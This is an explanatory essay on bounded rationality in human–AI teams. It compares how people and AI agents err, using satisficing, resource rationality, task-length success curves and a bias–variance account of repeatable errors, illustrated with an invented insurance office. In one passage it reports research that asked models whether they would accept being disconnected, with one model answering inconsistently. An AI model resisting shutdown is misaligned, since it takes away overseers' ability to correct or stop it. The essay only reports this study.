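# Bounded rationality in human–AI teams: how people and AI agents fail differently, and what that means for trust

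## Bounded rationality and the mixed team

Bounded rationality means choosing as well as limited time, information and computing power allow, rather than finding the best option overall. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). Simon had people and organisations in mind, but AI systems also work with partial information and finite computation. Their limits differ from a person's, and so do many of their mistakes. These differences matter most in a mixed team, where at least one person and one AI agent share a task and depend on each other's work.

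### Why real decision-makers cannot optimise

Mid-twentieth-century economists explained choices using "economic man", an imaginary figure who knows every option, foresees what each would bring and can calculate which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing this figure with a decision-maker whose knowledge and computing capacity resemble those of real organisms.

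In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) lists four conditions that the classical model sets. The decision-maker must know all the alternatives, and must know or be able to compute the consequences of each. They must also be certain how they value those consequences, now and in the future, and be able to compare them on one consistent scale, however different they are.

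Simon had run into the problem in the 1930s, while studying how two agencies jointly managed Milwaukee's public playgrounds. Their heads seemed to agree on what the programme was for, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to split money between maintenance and supervising play. The textbook answer was to move money between the two until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. Neither official could do this, because nobody had a way to measure what a dollar spent on either produced.

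Chess shows that full information does not remove the difficulty. Simon estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. A player can examine far fewer by looking for a clearly winning position and exploring only the lines that bear on reaching it. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he reduced the number of lines to fewer than 100 in each.

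Two chess positions are not much evidence, and Simon acknowledged that the 1955 model rested on "casual empiricism". His stronger claim was that there was no evidence that people facing complicated choices perform the calculations the classical theory requires. By 1978 he could also cite field studies of how companies had made particular decisions.

### Stopping at good enough

Simon's alternative is called satisficing. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, meaning how good an option has to be, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. The level changes with experience, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they aren't.

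Simon's illustration was a house sale. In a small version of it, a seller has three days and gets one offer each day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000. A refused offer is gone, and on the third day the seller must take whatever comes. Simon proved that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting, so the seller works backwards from the last day. The third day's offer averages $15,000, so that is the threshold for the second day. A seller who reaches the second day therefore gets $20,000 a third of the time and an average of $15,000 otherwise, or $16,667 overall. That is the threshold for the first day, when only a $20,000 offer is high enough. A seller who follows this rule can expect $17,778.

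The rule is optimal, but it requires the seller to know the probability of every offer on every remaining day. A seller without that knowledge might accept the first offer of at least $15,000. Under the same conditions, this brings in $17,222 on average, compared with $15,000 for accepting the first offer whatever its size. The simple threshold therefore achieves four-fifths of the gain that perfect calculation would add.

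It does depend on a sensible threshold. A seller who holds out for $25,000 refuses the first two offers, accepts the third whatever it is, and ends up with $15,000 on average, no more than someone who never searched. This is why Simon's seller adjusts, starting high and revising the price as offers come in.

Simon thought it was unrealistic to expect the seller to work out the optimal amount of searching, as an economist might suggest, because the seller would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation that was already too complicated to calculate.

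### Satisficing, bias and resource rationality

Writers on bounded rationality often confuse satisficing with systematic bias and resource rationality. Satisficing is a procedure for choosing. A systematic bias is a pattern in the results, where errors repeatedly go in the same direction. Resource rationality is a standard for judging procedures, and it takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires.

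The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made biases famous in the 1970s. One is anchoring, in which a person's estimate stays too close to the number they started from. Another is base-rate neglect, in which vivid details of a case lead a person to overlook how common such cases are. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* traces anchoring to too much weight on earlier beliefs and base-rate neglect to too much weight on the evidence at hand. Calling an error a bias means measuring it against some ideal, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* classifies Tversky and Kahneman's work as a study of how people fail to meet the standard of rationality, and Simon's as an attempt to change that standard.

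Resource rationality changes the standard in a precise way. The statistician Leonard Savage had noticed the need for it in 1967. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would, under the classical theory, have to compute that digit, which is a waste if the computation costs more than the prize. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, put the cost into the formula. In slightly simplified form:

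`h* = argmax over h in H of ( E[u(result) | h] − E[cost | h] )`

Here H is the set of methods the decision-maker can carry out, and h is any one of them. The first term is the expected value (utility, u) of the result of using h. The second is the expected cost of the time and mental effort h uses, which the decision-maker could have spent on something else. The resource-rational method, h*, is the one for which the first term minus the second is largest.

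An invented insurance office shows how an error can be rational under this formula. A claims handler can read a claim quickly, which takes 6 minutes and gives the wrong decision 10% of the time, or review it fully, which takes 36 minutes and gives the wrong decision 4% of the time. Suppose the handler's time costs $1 a minute and a wrong decision costs the office $200. The quick read then costs $6 in time and an average of $20 in mistakes, $26 in all. The full review costs $36 plus $8, or $44. The quick read wins, and over 1,000 claims the office accepts 60 mistakes that it knew how to avoid. Only when a mistake costs more than $500 does the full review become the better method. (The sum counts costs to the office. A claimant whose valid claim the office refuses may see it differently.)

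The same reasoning can explain errors that consistently go in one direction. Suppose the handler estimates a repair bill by starting from the amount claimed and correcting it in small steps. Each step takes time, and later steps improve the estimate less. A handler who stops when the next step is no longer worth the time will tend to end up too close to the claimed amount. *Pause before action* describes a similar model, in which a person repeatedly considers a small change to the estimate and is more likely to accept it if the new value seems more probable. An error can therefore be rational by the resource-rational standard even though it counts as a bias by the classical one.

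Lieder and Griffiths report research on how well people meet the second standard. People's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, although their choices matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of a set of dots is moving, people are too slow rather than too hasty, gathering more evidence than is optimal. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to say how resource-rational people are.

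The formula also faces a difficulty in principle, which Simon raised in 1955, because the decision-maker generally doesn't know these costs. Lieder and Griffiths answer that nobody has to solve the formula on the spot, because evolution, learning and development have already found good methods for most decisions. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the adaptation problem this answer leaves to evolution is itself intractable, meaning that the computation it requires becomes infeasible as the problem grows. The proof weakens the presumption that people's methods must be close to the best available, though it doesn't show that they are bad. An analyst who is free to choose the cost of thinking can also make many errors look rational, so the formula explains most where someone has measured that cost independently.

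### AI agents and three ways to team up with them

AI researchers worked out a version of the resource-rational standard for programs running on limited hardware before psychologists applied it to people. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) treat the standard as a way to model both human and artificial cognition.

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that takes several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, breaks it into four parts: a goal, a memory that persists between interactions, an interface through which the agent observes and acts, and a "policy generator" that works out what to do as the situation unfolds. By this definition, a language model that answers one prompt and retains nothing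 is not an agent. A script that refuses every claim above a set sum is not an agent either, because its author fixed its behaviour in advance.

Foster argues that agents satisfice because they cannot compute the best course of action over all possible futures and have to generate one that looks adequate. They also have to decide how much computation, money and human attention to use in making a decision, which is the question behind the formula above. An agent that passes a hard claim to a colleague uses some of the colleague's time to reduce its own errors.

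People and agents can divide the work in three main ways. In the first, the AI advises and the person decides. The agent in the insurance office recommends approval or refusal, and the handler decides. A bad recommendation does harm only if the handler follows it, but the handler can also overrule a good one.

Under the second arrangement, the AI acts and the person checks. The agent settles claims itself, and the handler reviews some or all of them before or after payment. The agent's mistake stands unless someone catches it. Foster points out that a continuously running agent acts between human observations, so a person may notice a problem long after the decisions that caused it.

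Under the third, both act on shared work. The agent might collect the documents and draft an assessment while the handler telephones the claimant and amends the file, with each picking up where the other left off. One partner's mistake can then become the other's starting point, and it may be hard to tell whose it was. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) observes that AI systems can shape how people coordinate as well as the work they produce, so the agent's influence also goes beyond its own share of the task.

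### Trust and reliance

Trust is the expectation that a partner will perform well when depended on. Reliance is the act of depending on the partner, by following its advice or leaving its work unchecked.

People's reliance on an AI agent doesn't always match their trust in it. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter by a US expert committee, describes trust as one of several influences on reliance, alongside self-confidence, workload and the demands of the task. A handler with forty files left on a Friday afternoon may approve the agent's decisions despite having little confidence in them. Another may trust the agent but still check everything because the office rules require it. Relying on the AI can make sense even when it is worse than the person at the task, if doing so frees the person for something more important.

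Many studies nevertheless measure trust by how often people follow a system's advice. People might follow it often because they have confidence in the system, but they might equally do so because they are short of time or doubt themselves. The distinction between trusting a system and following its advice also matters for calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the partner is on the kind of case at hand, because a person can judge an agent accurately and still lack the time to act on that judgment.

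### A thousand claims

Suppose the insurance office has 1,000 claims to approve or refuse. The handler and the agent separately judge every claim, and an auditor later establishes the right answer for each. Every mistake costs the same. The handler misjudges 100 claims and the agent misjudges 60.

If the office must give the whole job to either the handler or the agent and cares only about accuracy, the agent is the better choice because it makes 40 fewer mistakes. But their separate totals are a poor guide to how well they could do together. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes that human–AI teams routinely do worse than their better member working alone, so adding a handler to the agent could easily raise the total above 60 mistakes.

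The counts don't measure whether the errors repeat. Given the same 1,000 claims tomorrow, the agent may misjudge the same 60 or a different 60. If the errors repeat, there is a stable problem to find and perhaps correct. If they change, the agent might get a claim right on a second attempt, and last week's list of errors is little help in finding this week's.

The counts also do not measure whether a partner can foresee the errors. If the agent's mistakes cluster in a recognisable type of claim, such as those with handwritten invoices, the handler can take over those claims and leave the rest to the agent. A handler who cannot predict where the mistakes are has to read about 17 claims for each one found. People do not always predict well. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* cites studies in which users formed incomplete or incorrect pictures of how a system behaves.

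It also matters how much the partners' mistakes overlap, which can't be worked out from the counts of 100 and 60. All 60 of the agent's mistakes could fall among the handler's 100, in which case the handler's judgement is wrong on every claim where the agent needs correcting. Or the two sets could be separate, so that on each of the 160 claims that one partner gets wrong, the other has the right answer. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives limits on team performance that hold just as well when the second partner is another person, and it recommends estimating the correlation between the partners' errors before deployment.

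## The limits of people and of AI agents compared

Whether the handler's 100 mistakes and the agent's 60 are on the same claims depends partly on why each makes them. People and machines work under different limits, which seems a good reason to expect different mistakes. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths has described the human limits and their consequences.

### Three human limits

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that much of what people regard as intelligence is a response to limited time, computation and communication.

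People have less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime, and to survive they had to learn some things, such as how to recognise a tiger, without seeing thousands of examples. They therefore rely on strong inductive biases, which are whatever a learner brings to a problem besides the data. Machines can use more data instead. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person talking non-stop at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to produce that much.

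People have limited computation because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. They cope by breaking problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube, for example, memorise up to a few hundred sequences of turns, work through intermediate goals such as completing one side, and finish in around 50 moves. Computers have shown that 20 moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions have so little structure that storing them takes an enormous lookup table, whereas the human method fits in a booklet.

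People also cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Language, teaching, writing and institutions that outlive their members partly make up for this. A machine can pass what it has learned directly to another machine.

Griffiths expects AI systems without human limits to lack some of the traits that come with them. By the same reasoning, machines that face human-like limits may resemble people. For instance, a program that has to adapt to a new user within a few interactions needs good inductive biases, just as a person does.

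### Limit by limit

An agent's closest equivalent to working memory is its context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. A person can hold only a handful of items in mind, while a context window can hold a whole claim file. But a model may not use everything in the window well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result and the next numbers from two lists. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 at the long one. In a later experiment on new problems, most of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists, which added 144 tokens to the prompt. A second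 model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the same steps in a longer task, and the longer lists accounted for about half of its drop. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a leading agent reading insurance claims.

People get tired, and their attention lapses when they check long runs of mostly correct work, so handlers need breaks. An agent that opens each claim in a fresh session is in the same condition for the thousandth as for the first, but its performance can decline within one long session in a way that looks like fatigue. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell to about that of a short task. An agent partway through a long task may therefore need a fresh session and a reliable note of where the work stands.

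AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. Agents look up fewer things and often write code in one go, where a person would revise it repeatedly.

AI agents have more trouble than people learning from one task to the next. A handler who discovers on Monday that a certain garage inflates its invoices will probably remember on Tuesday. An agent's language model normally doesn't change while it is in use, so the agent can use Monday's discovery only if it is in the agent's notes or instructions. This is partly offset because the office can give every copy of the agent corrected instructions at once, whereas handlers have to tell each other. But a mistake in the instructions spreads to every copy just as easily.

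Agents also lack unwritten local knowledge, such as which broker always sends the forms late or what the manager meant by "use your judgement". METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to people and agents alike, and points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge. It compares its measurements to the work of a new employee or a freelancer. The comparison is useful because this limit has little to do with whether the worker is a person or an AI. A person on their first day also lacks this knowledge, and an agent with access to years of correspondence might have more of it.

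### From different limits to different errors

Predicting mistakes from these differences requires assuming that the limits do differ, that they shape how people and agents solve problems, and that different methods fail on different cases.

People and AI agents have different limits, but some of the differences depend on how an office uses its agent. An agent has only as much computation as someone will pay for, so if the office caps its reasoning to save money, the agent is short of computation much as a hurried handler is short of time.

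Limits are one of the things that shape methods. A person can solve a Rubik's cube with a booklet and a computer can solve it with a lookup table, and their methods differ partly because their limits do. Both solve the cube, so different methods don't always lead to different results. They can also fail together when the problem is in the case itself. For example, a page missing from a claim file may mislead both the handler and the agent.

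The main objection is that a language model could pick up human errors in training, even if it had none of the limits that produced those errors in people. Models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further towards answers that people judge to be good, so the errors could come from either source.

### Human-like biases in models

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that earlier language models made the quick, intuitive mistakes that people make, but that these mistakes disappeared in ChatGPT.

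*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a large set of tests that psychologists and economists had designed for people. These included tests for base-rate neglect, the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what you have already put into it) and the gambler's fallacy (expecting a run of bad luck to make good luck more likely). Larger models generally scored as more rational. Some of the models' responses resembled people's and others were very different. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 2, which are now old. Some of the tests were questionnaires about the respondent's own habits of thought, which may reveal little about how a model decides.

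People and language models differ more clearly in causal reasoning. Suppose a damp wall could be caused by either a burst pipe or heavy rain. Learning that it rained heavily should make a burst pipe seem less likely, because the rain already explains the damp. People typically adjust too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* finds that most language models don't show this bias, and that they follow rules more strictly than people, who seem to allow for causes that nobody has mentioned. Following rules strictly helps when the problem includes everything relevant, but it may work less well when something is missing, as is often the case with a claim file.

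Other evidence suggests that people and AI agents share some errors. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that people and language models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. A model's errors can depend on what a problem is about as well as on its logic, but they dispute that this proves the model reasons unlike a person. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examines how agents respond to the way options are presented, for example when one is marked as the default. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to such nudges, but not immune. It was also expensive. For GPT-5 with a default option present, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort about 100 times as much.

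That result bears on the objection about training, because it suggests that how human an agent's errors look can depend on how much reasoning it is allowed. An office that switches its agent to a setting with less reasoning could make it easier to sway without changing the model. So training on human text weakens the inference that different limits lead to different errors, but doesn't reverse it. Which errors carry over seems to depend on the model, the task and the amount of reasoning.

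### Whether the same problems cost people and models effort

A related dispute concerns effort. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of tokens in those steps roughly measures how much computation a problem took. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compares these token counts with the time people spent on the same problems.

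*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the published results and the argument that followed. Across seven reasoning tasks, people tended to take longer on problems where the model DeepSeek-R1 produced longer reasoning. Among problems of the same type, the correlation averaged 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Between task types, the correlation was 0.97, but this figure is based on only seven data points.

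Three published critiques followed. Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about problems as trivial as 2 + 2, so they suspected that it had learned how long an answer should look. Yueqing Hu, who later co-wrote the Hu and Wang study, objected that the written steps may not reflect the computation that produces the answer. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were reporting a robust pattern in which problems demand more work, not claiming that people and models use the same procedure. On that reading, Dujmović's point barely weakens the finding, but it rules out the stronger conclusions a reader might draw.

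Hu and Wang tested two models at three effort settings on six of the tasks. Correlations with human response times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 within tasks and were about 0.89 across tasks, whatever the setting. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort and that the setting only imposes an upper limit. But the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and on arithmetic the token counts were practically the same at low and high effort. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a model thought much more or much less. Their comparisons of easier and harder arithmetic are better evidence that reasoning length follows difficulty. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models used more tokens on problems with an extra number or with digits to carry.

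Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, studied problems whose difficulty is harder to judge from their form. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. The 120 participants read the beginning and end of very short stories and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. Seven reasoning models answered the same questions, which covered 160 stories. After adjusting for text length, the correlation between a model's token count and people's response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and the gap between it and the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was too small to be statistically reliable.

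In the same experiment, people and models tended to fail on the same stories. The share of models that got a story right had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who did. People were right 85% of the time on stories that at least three-quarters of the models got right, and 49% of the time on stories that at least three-quarters got wrong. The lower figure is about what people would score by tossing a coin, so some of those stories may have no clear answer. Ambiguity would produce the same correlation as a shared flaw in reasoning, and it is probably the more common of the two in an insurance office.

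The match in effort also has limits. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people and reasoning models on 50 items involving pseudowords, made-up strings of letters that resemble words. One model, o4-mini, used more tokens on items that took people longer, but the results didn't support a general correspondence. Reasoning length seems to follow human effort best on problems that both people and models solve step by step. Even on those problems, the match is weak evidence about errors, since a handler and an agent may both struggle with a claim and only one of them get it wrong.

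### Whether models spend effort where it pays

Extra work on hard problems is resource-rational only if its benefit outweighs the effort. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) looked for resource-rationality in models that had received no explicit reward for saving effort. Each of 3,000 problems listed between 3 and 16 variables, and the model had to work out from a set of observations which two of them determined an outcome. It could test the possible pairs in turn, or use each observation to eliminate pairs, which requires keeping track of all the pairs that remain.

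With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs one by one, and as the number grew they shifted towards elimination. They shifted less, or hardly at all, when the outcome followed an "exactly one of the two" rule, under which each observation eliminates fewer pairs. Hu, Roshan and Varma interpret this as resource rationality that emerged without anyone training for it. The models did adapt to the problem, but the argument that they chose the less demanding strategy rests on assumptions, because the experiment didn't measure how demanding it is for a model to keep track of many pairs.

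*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science. GPT-5.5 answered 86% correctly for $28.20 at medium effort and 90% correctly for $79.60 at its highest setting. The extra effort bought eight more right answers at about $6.40 each, which the resource-rational formula says is worth paying only if a wrong answer costs more than that. It would be well worth paying at the insurance office, where a mistake costs $200, provided that claims respond to extra reasoning as these problems did, but probably not for sorting the post.

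Models also differ greatly in how much they write for the same result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same, 82.5% and 82%, but the DeepSeek model used 26 times as many tokens. Du and colleagues had picked problems on which token use varied widely, so ordinary work may show smaller gaps. DeepSeek's longer answers were still cheaper, at $4.70 for the full set against $9.50 for GPT-5.4, because DeepSeek charged much less per token. Token counts can therefore be a misleading measure of cost between suppliers.

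*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that reasoning accounts for a median of 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models, and that higher reasoning settings often improve accuracy only slightly. A long search isn't a sign of a good answer either, since the agent may be stuck. In *How AI agents search*, correct answers generally came from shorter searches with fewer repeated queries, although the effects were small and some agents didn't show them.

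### How success falls with task length

Suppose a complicated claim requires ten judgements in a row, and a mistake in any one can spoil the result. An agent that gets each judgement right 94% of the time, as the office's agent does on ordinary claims, would get all ten right only 54% of the time. The handler, at 90% per judgement, would get all ten right 35% of the time. Both figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody catches and fixes a mistake.

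Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents' success falls with task length in just this way. The data came from METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured the length of each task by how long it took a skilled person. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task stays the same however far it has already got. The minutes here are minutes of human working time, since the agent itself may be much faster. Success then decays like a radioactive element:

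`S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)`

S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To find the length at which it succeeds with some other probability p, rearrange the formula:

`t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)`

For an agent with a half-life of one hour and a target success rate of 80%, this gives a task length of 60 × 0.322, or about 19 minutes. The length falls to 9 minutes for a 90% target and 52 seconds for 99%. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the same agent's 50% chance on a one-hour task becomes 25% on a two-hour task.

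People's success fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to around 6% by twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Ord also noted that the human data mixed people of different ability, which could explain the slower fall. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the weaker ones would fail mostly on the shorter tasks, and the successes on long tasks would come largely from the stronger ones.

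The agents didn't fit the formula exactly either. It implies that the 80% length should be about a third of the 50% length. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that it was between a quarter and a sixth, which for a one-hour half-life means 10 to 15 minutes instead of 19. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data using a more flexible curve:

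`S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)`

This is the original formula when k is 1. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes an alternative that fits about as well as the original half-life model. It treats each attempt as a contest between the agent and the task, with longer tasks as stronger opponents. In the simplest version, the agent's chance of success is h / (h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The table shows the success rates each curve predicts when success at one hour is 50%.

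| Curve | Length at which success is 80% | Success at 2 hours | Success at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 19 minutes | 25% | 0.4% |
| Falling hazard, typical agent (k = 0.6) | 9 minutes | 35% | 9% |
| Falling hazard, people (k = 0.37) | 3 minutes | 41% | 22% |
| Contest between agent and task | 15 minutes | 33% | 11% |

The curves diverge further towards the extremes. The curve fitted to people implies that they reach 99% reliability only on tasks lasting 0.04 seconds. That is implausibly short, and a good reason not to extrapolate any of these curves far beyond the data. Ord also calls the task lengths for 99% reliability deeply uncertain.

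Another problem is that k may not describe how the hazard changes during a task. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within every task, but half of the tasks are hard for it, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. It succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, that rate would imply 20% success on two-hour tasks, but this mixture gives 36%. The hazard therefore appears to fall, even though it is constant within each task. Zhao proves that curves of the shapes fitted to METR's data can't show that the hazard falls within tasks, because a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could always have produced them.

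METR's results suggest that tasks of similar length vary a great deal in difficulty. GPT-5's 50% length, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six attempts (METR's usual number) would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

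Under certain assumptions, researchers can separate the two explanations by using repeated attempts at the same task. Zhao did this and found no evidence that agents' hazard falls as a task goes on. It appeared to rise for some of the strongest models, including all five in the older of METR's two data releases. This analysis assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own, but Zhao's arithmetic experiments showed that this is not always true. The contrast between people and agents is at least as uncertain, because the human figure may still reflect a mixture of abilities.

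The newest agents are difficult to test. When METR (2026) announced a larger set of tasks in January, it acknowledged that few of them were still too hard for the latest models. Since May, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but they would not show when during a task agents fail. To find that out, Zhao recommends that testers use tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps, and record whether each attempt is still correct at fixed points along the way.

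## Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Repeated attempts at the same task can also show whether an agent makes the same mistake every time. Two agents with the same error rate can differ completely in this, and the office would need to handle them differently.

### Two agents that are each wrong 6% of the time

Suppose the insurance office is choosing between two agents, each of which misjudges about 60 of the 1,000 claims in a single run. Agent A misjudges the same 60 claims every time the office runs it. Agent B has an independent 6% chance of misjudging each claim in each run, so the claims it gets wrong change from run to run.

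The office now runs each agent three times and takes the majority decision. Agent A still makes 60 mistakes, because its three runs always agree. Agent B's majority decision is wrong only if at least two of the three runs are wrong, and the probability of that is:

`3 × 0.06² × 0.94 + 0.06³ = 0.0104`

That is about 10 claims in 1,000. At $200 a mistake, the 2,000 extra runs save the office roughly $9,900, so they are worth it if a run costs less than about $5. With Agent A, the extra runs would save nothing.

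The office can tell these two agents apart without an auditor by running each one twice on the same claims. Two runs of Agent A always give the same answers, while two runs of Agent B differ on about 113 claims. Those 113 include about 56 of the 60 mistakes from the first run, so a handler who reviewed them would find a mistake in about half of them, compared with one in 17 across all claims. Comparing runs doesn't help a handler find Agent A's mistakes, because the runs match on the 60 claims it gets wrong as well as on the other 940.

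### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians divide error into two parts. Bias is the error that remains in the average of many attempts, and variance measures how widely the individual attempts scatter around that average. With squared error, the two parts add up:

`error = bias² + variance`

(A third part, for mistakes in the "right" answers themselves, drops out if the auditor is never wrong.) To apply this to a claim, give a right decision a score of 1 and a wrong one a score of 0. If an agent has probability p of misjudging the claim, its average score is 1 − p, which falls short of a perfect score by p. Therefore:

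`bias² = p²`

`variance = p × (1 − p)`

`error = p² + p × (1 − p) = p`

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of claims, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. Agent A has a p of 1 on 60 claims and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0 on every claim and its error-incoherence is 0. Agent B has a p of 0.06 on every claim, so each claim has a variance of 0.0564 and an error of 0.06, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.94.

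A high value doesn't guarantee that voting will help. A hypothetical Agent C might have a 50% chance of misjudging each of 120 difficult claims and get all the others right. Half of its error is variance, but a majority of three runs is as likely as a single run to be wrong on each of those claims. If its chance of error on them were above 50%, voting would make errors more likely.

| Agent | Mistakes in one run | Mistakes after a majority of three | Sum of bias² | Sum of variances | Error-incoherence |
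|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the same 60 claims every time | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 6% chance on every claim | 60 | 10 | 3.6 | 56.4 | 0.94 |
| C: 50% chance on 120 claims | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |

The office can estimate error-incoherence from just two runs. Two independent attempts at a claim disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance, so the office can divide half the number of decisions that changed between runs by the average number of mistakes per run. For Agent B, that is 56.4 divided by 60, or 0.94 again.

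### Longer reasoning and less repeatable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this decomposition to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Statisticians traditionally use it to ask what would happen if they retrained a model on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and asked it the same question at least 30 times.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that are now well behind the best. The tasks were difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about the model's own behaviour, including whether it would accept being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample, though they chose that example because it was among the most variable.

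On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from ten different sets of example questions, with three answers for each set, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples as well as chance. The main decomposition there used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities, but squared error produced the same pattern. For the software repairs, attempts were compared by which automatic tests they passed.

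Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence was higher when the reasoning was longer. On the software tasks, it rose with the number of actions the model took. This was their most consistent result across models and tasks.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every difficulty level. On easy questions, a larger share of their remaining error was repeatable, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size. Hägele and colleagues call that last trend noisy. On the hardest MMLU questions, it also appeared in the Gemma 3 family but not in Llama 3. A larger model can have higher error-incoherence even if its answers vary less. For example, if bias² falls from 30 to 5 and variance falls from 30 to 15, total error drops by two-thirds but error-incoherence rises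 from 0.5 to 0.75.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias didn't change. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents, because their actions may be irreversible. An office can still have an agent decide a claim three times and use the majority decision before paying it.

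### What the critics said

Much of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence", which normally suggests muddled thinking or conflicting aims. The paper's definition gives an incoherence score of 0 to a broken agent that refuses every claim, and 0.999 to an excellent agent that makes a single random mistake in 1,000 claims. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues use the narrower term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

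Critics also thought the paper went too far in suggesting that failures of more capable AI may look like industrial accidents rather than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Bias on a science test mostly reflects what a model doesn't know, so it is poor evidence about the model's goals. This is a good objection to the forecast, but an office can still use the paper's measurements to judge whether a second run will fix a mistake.

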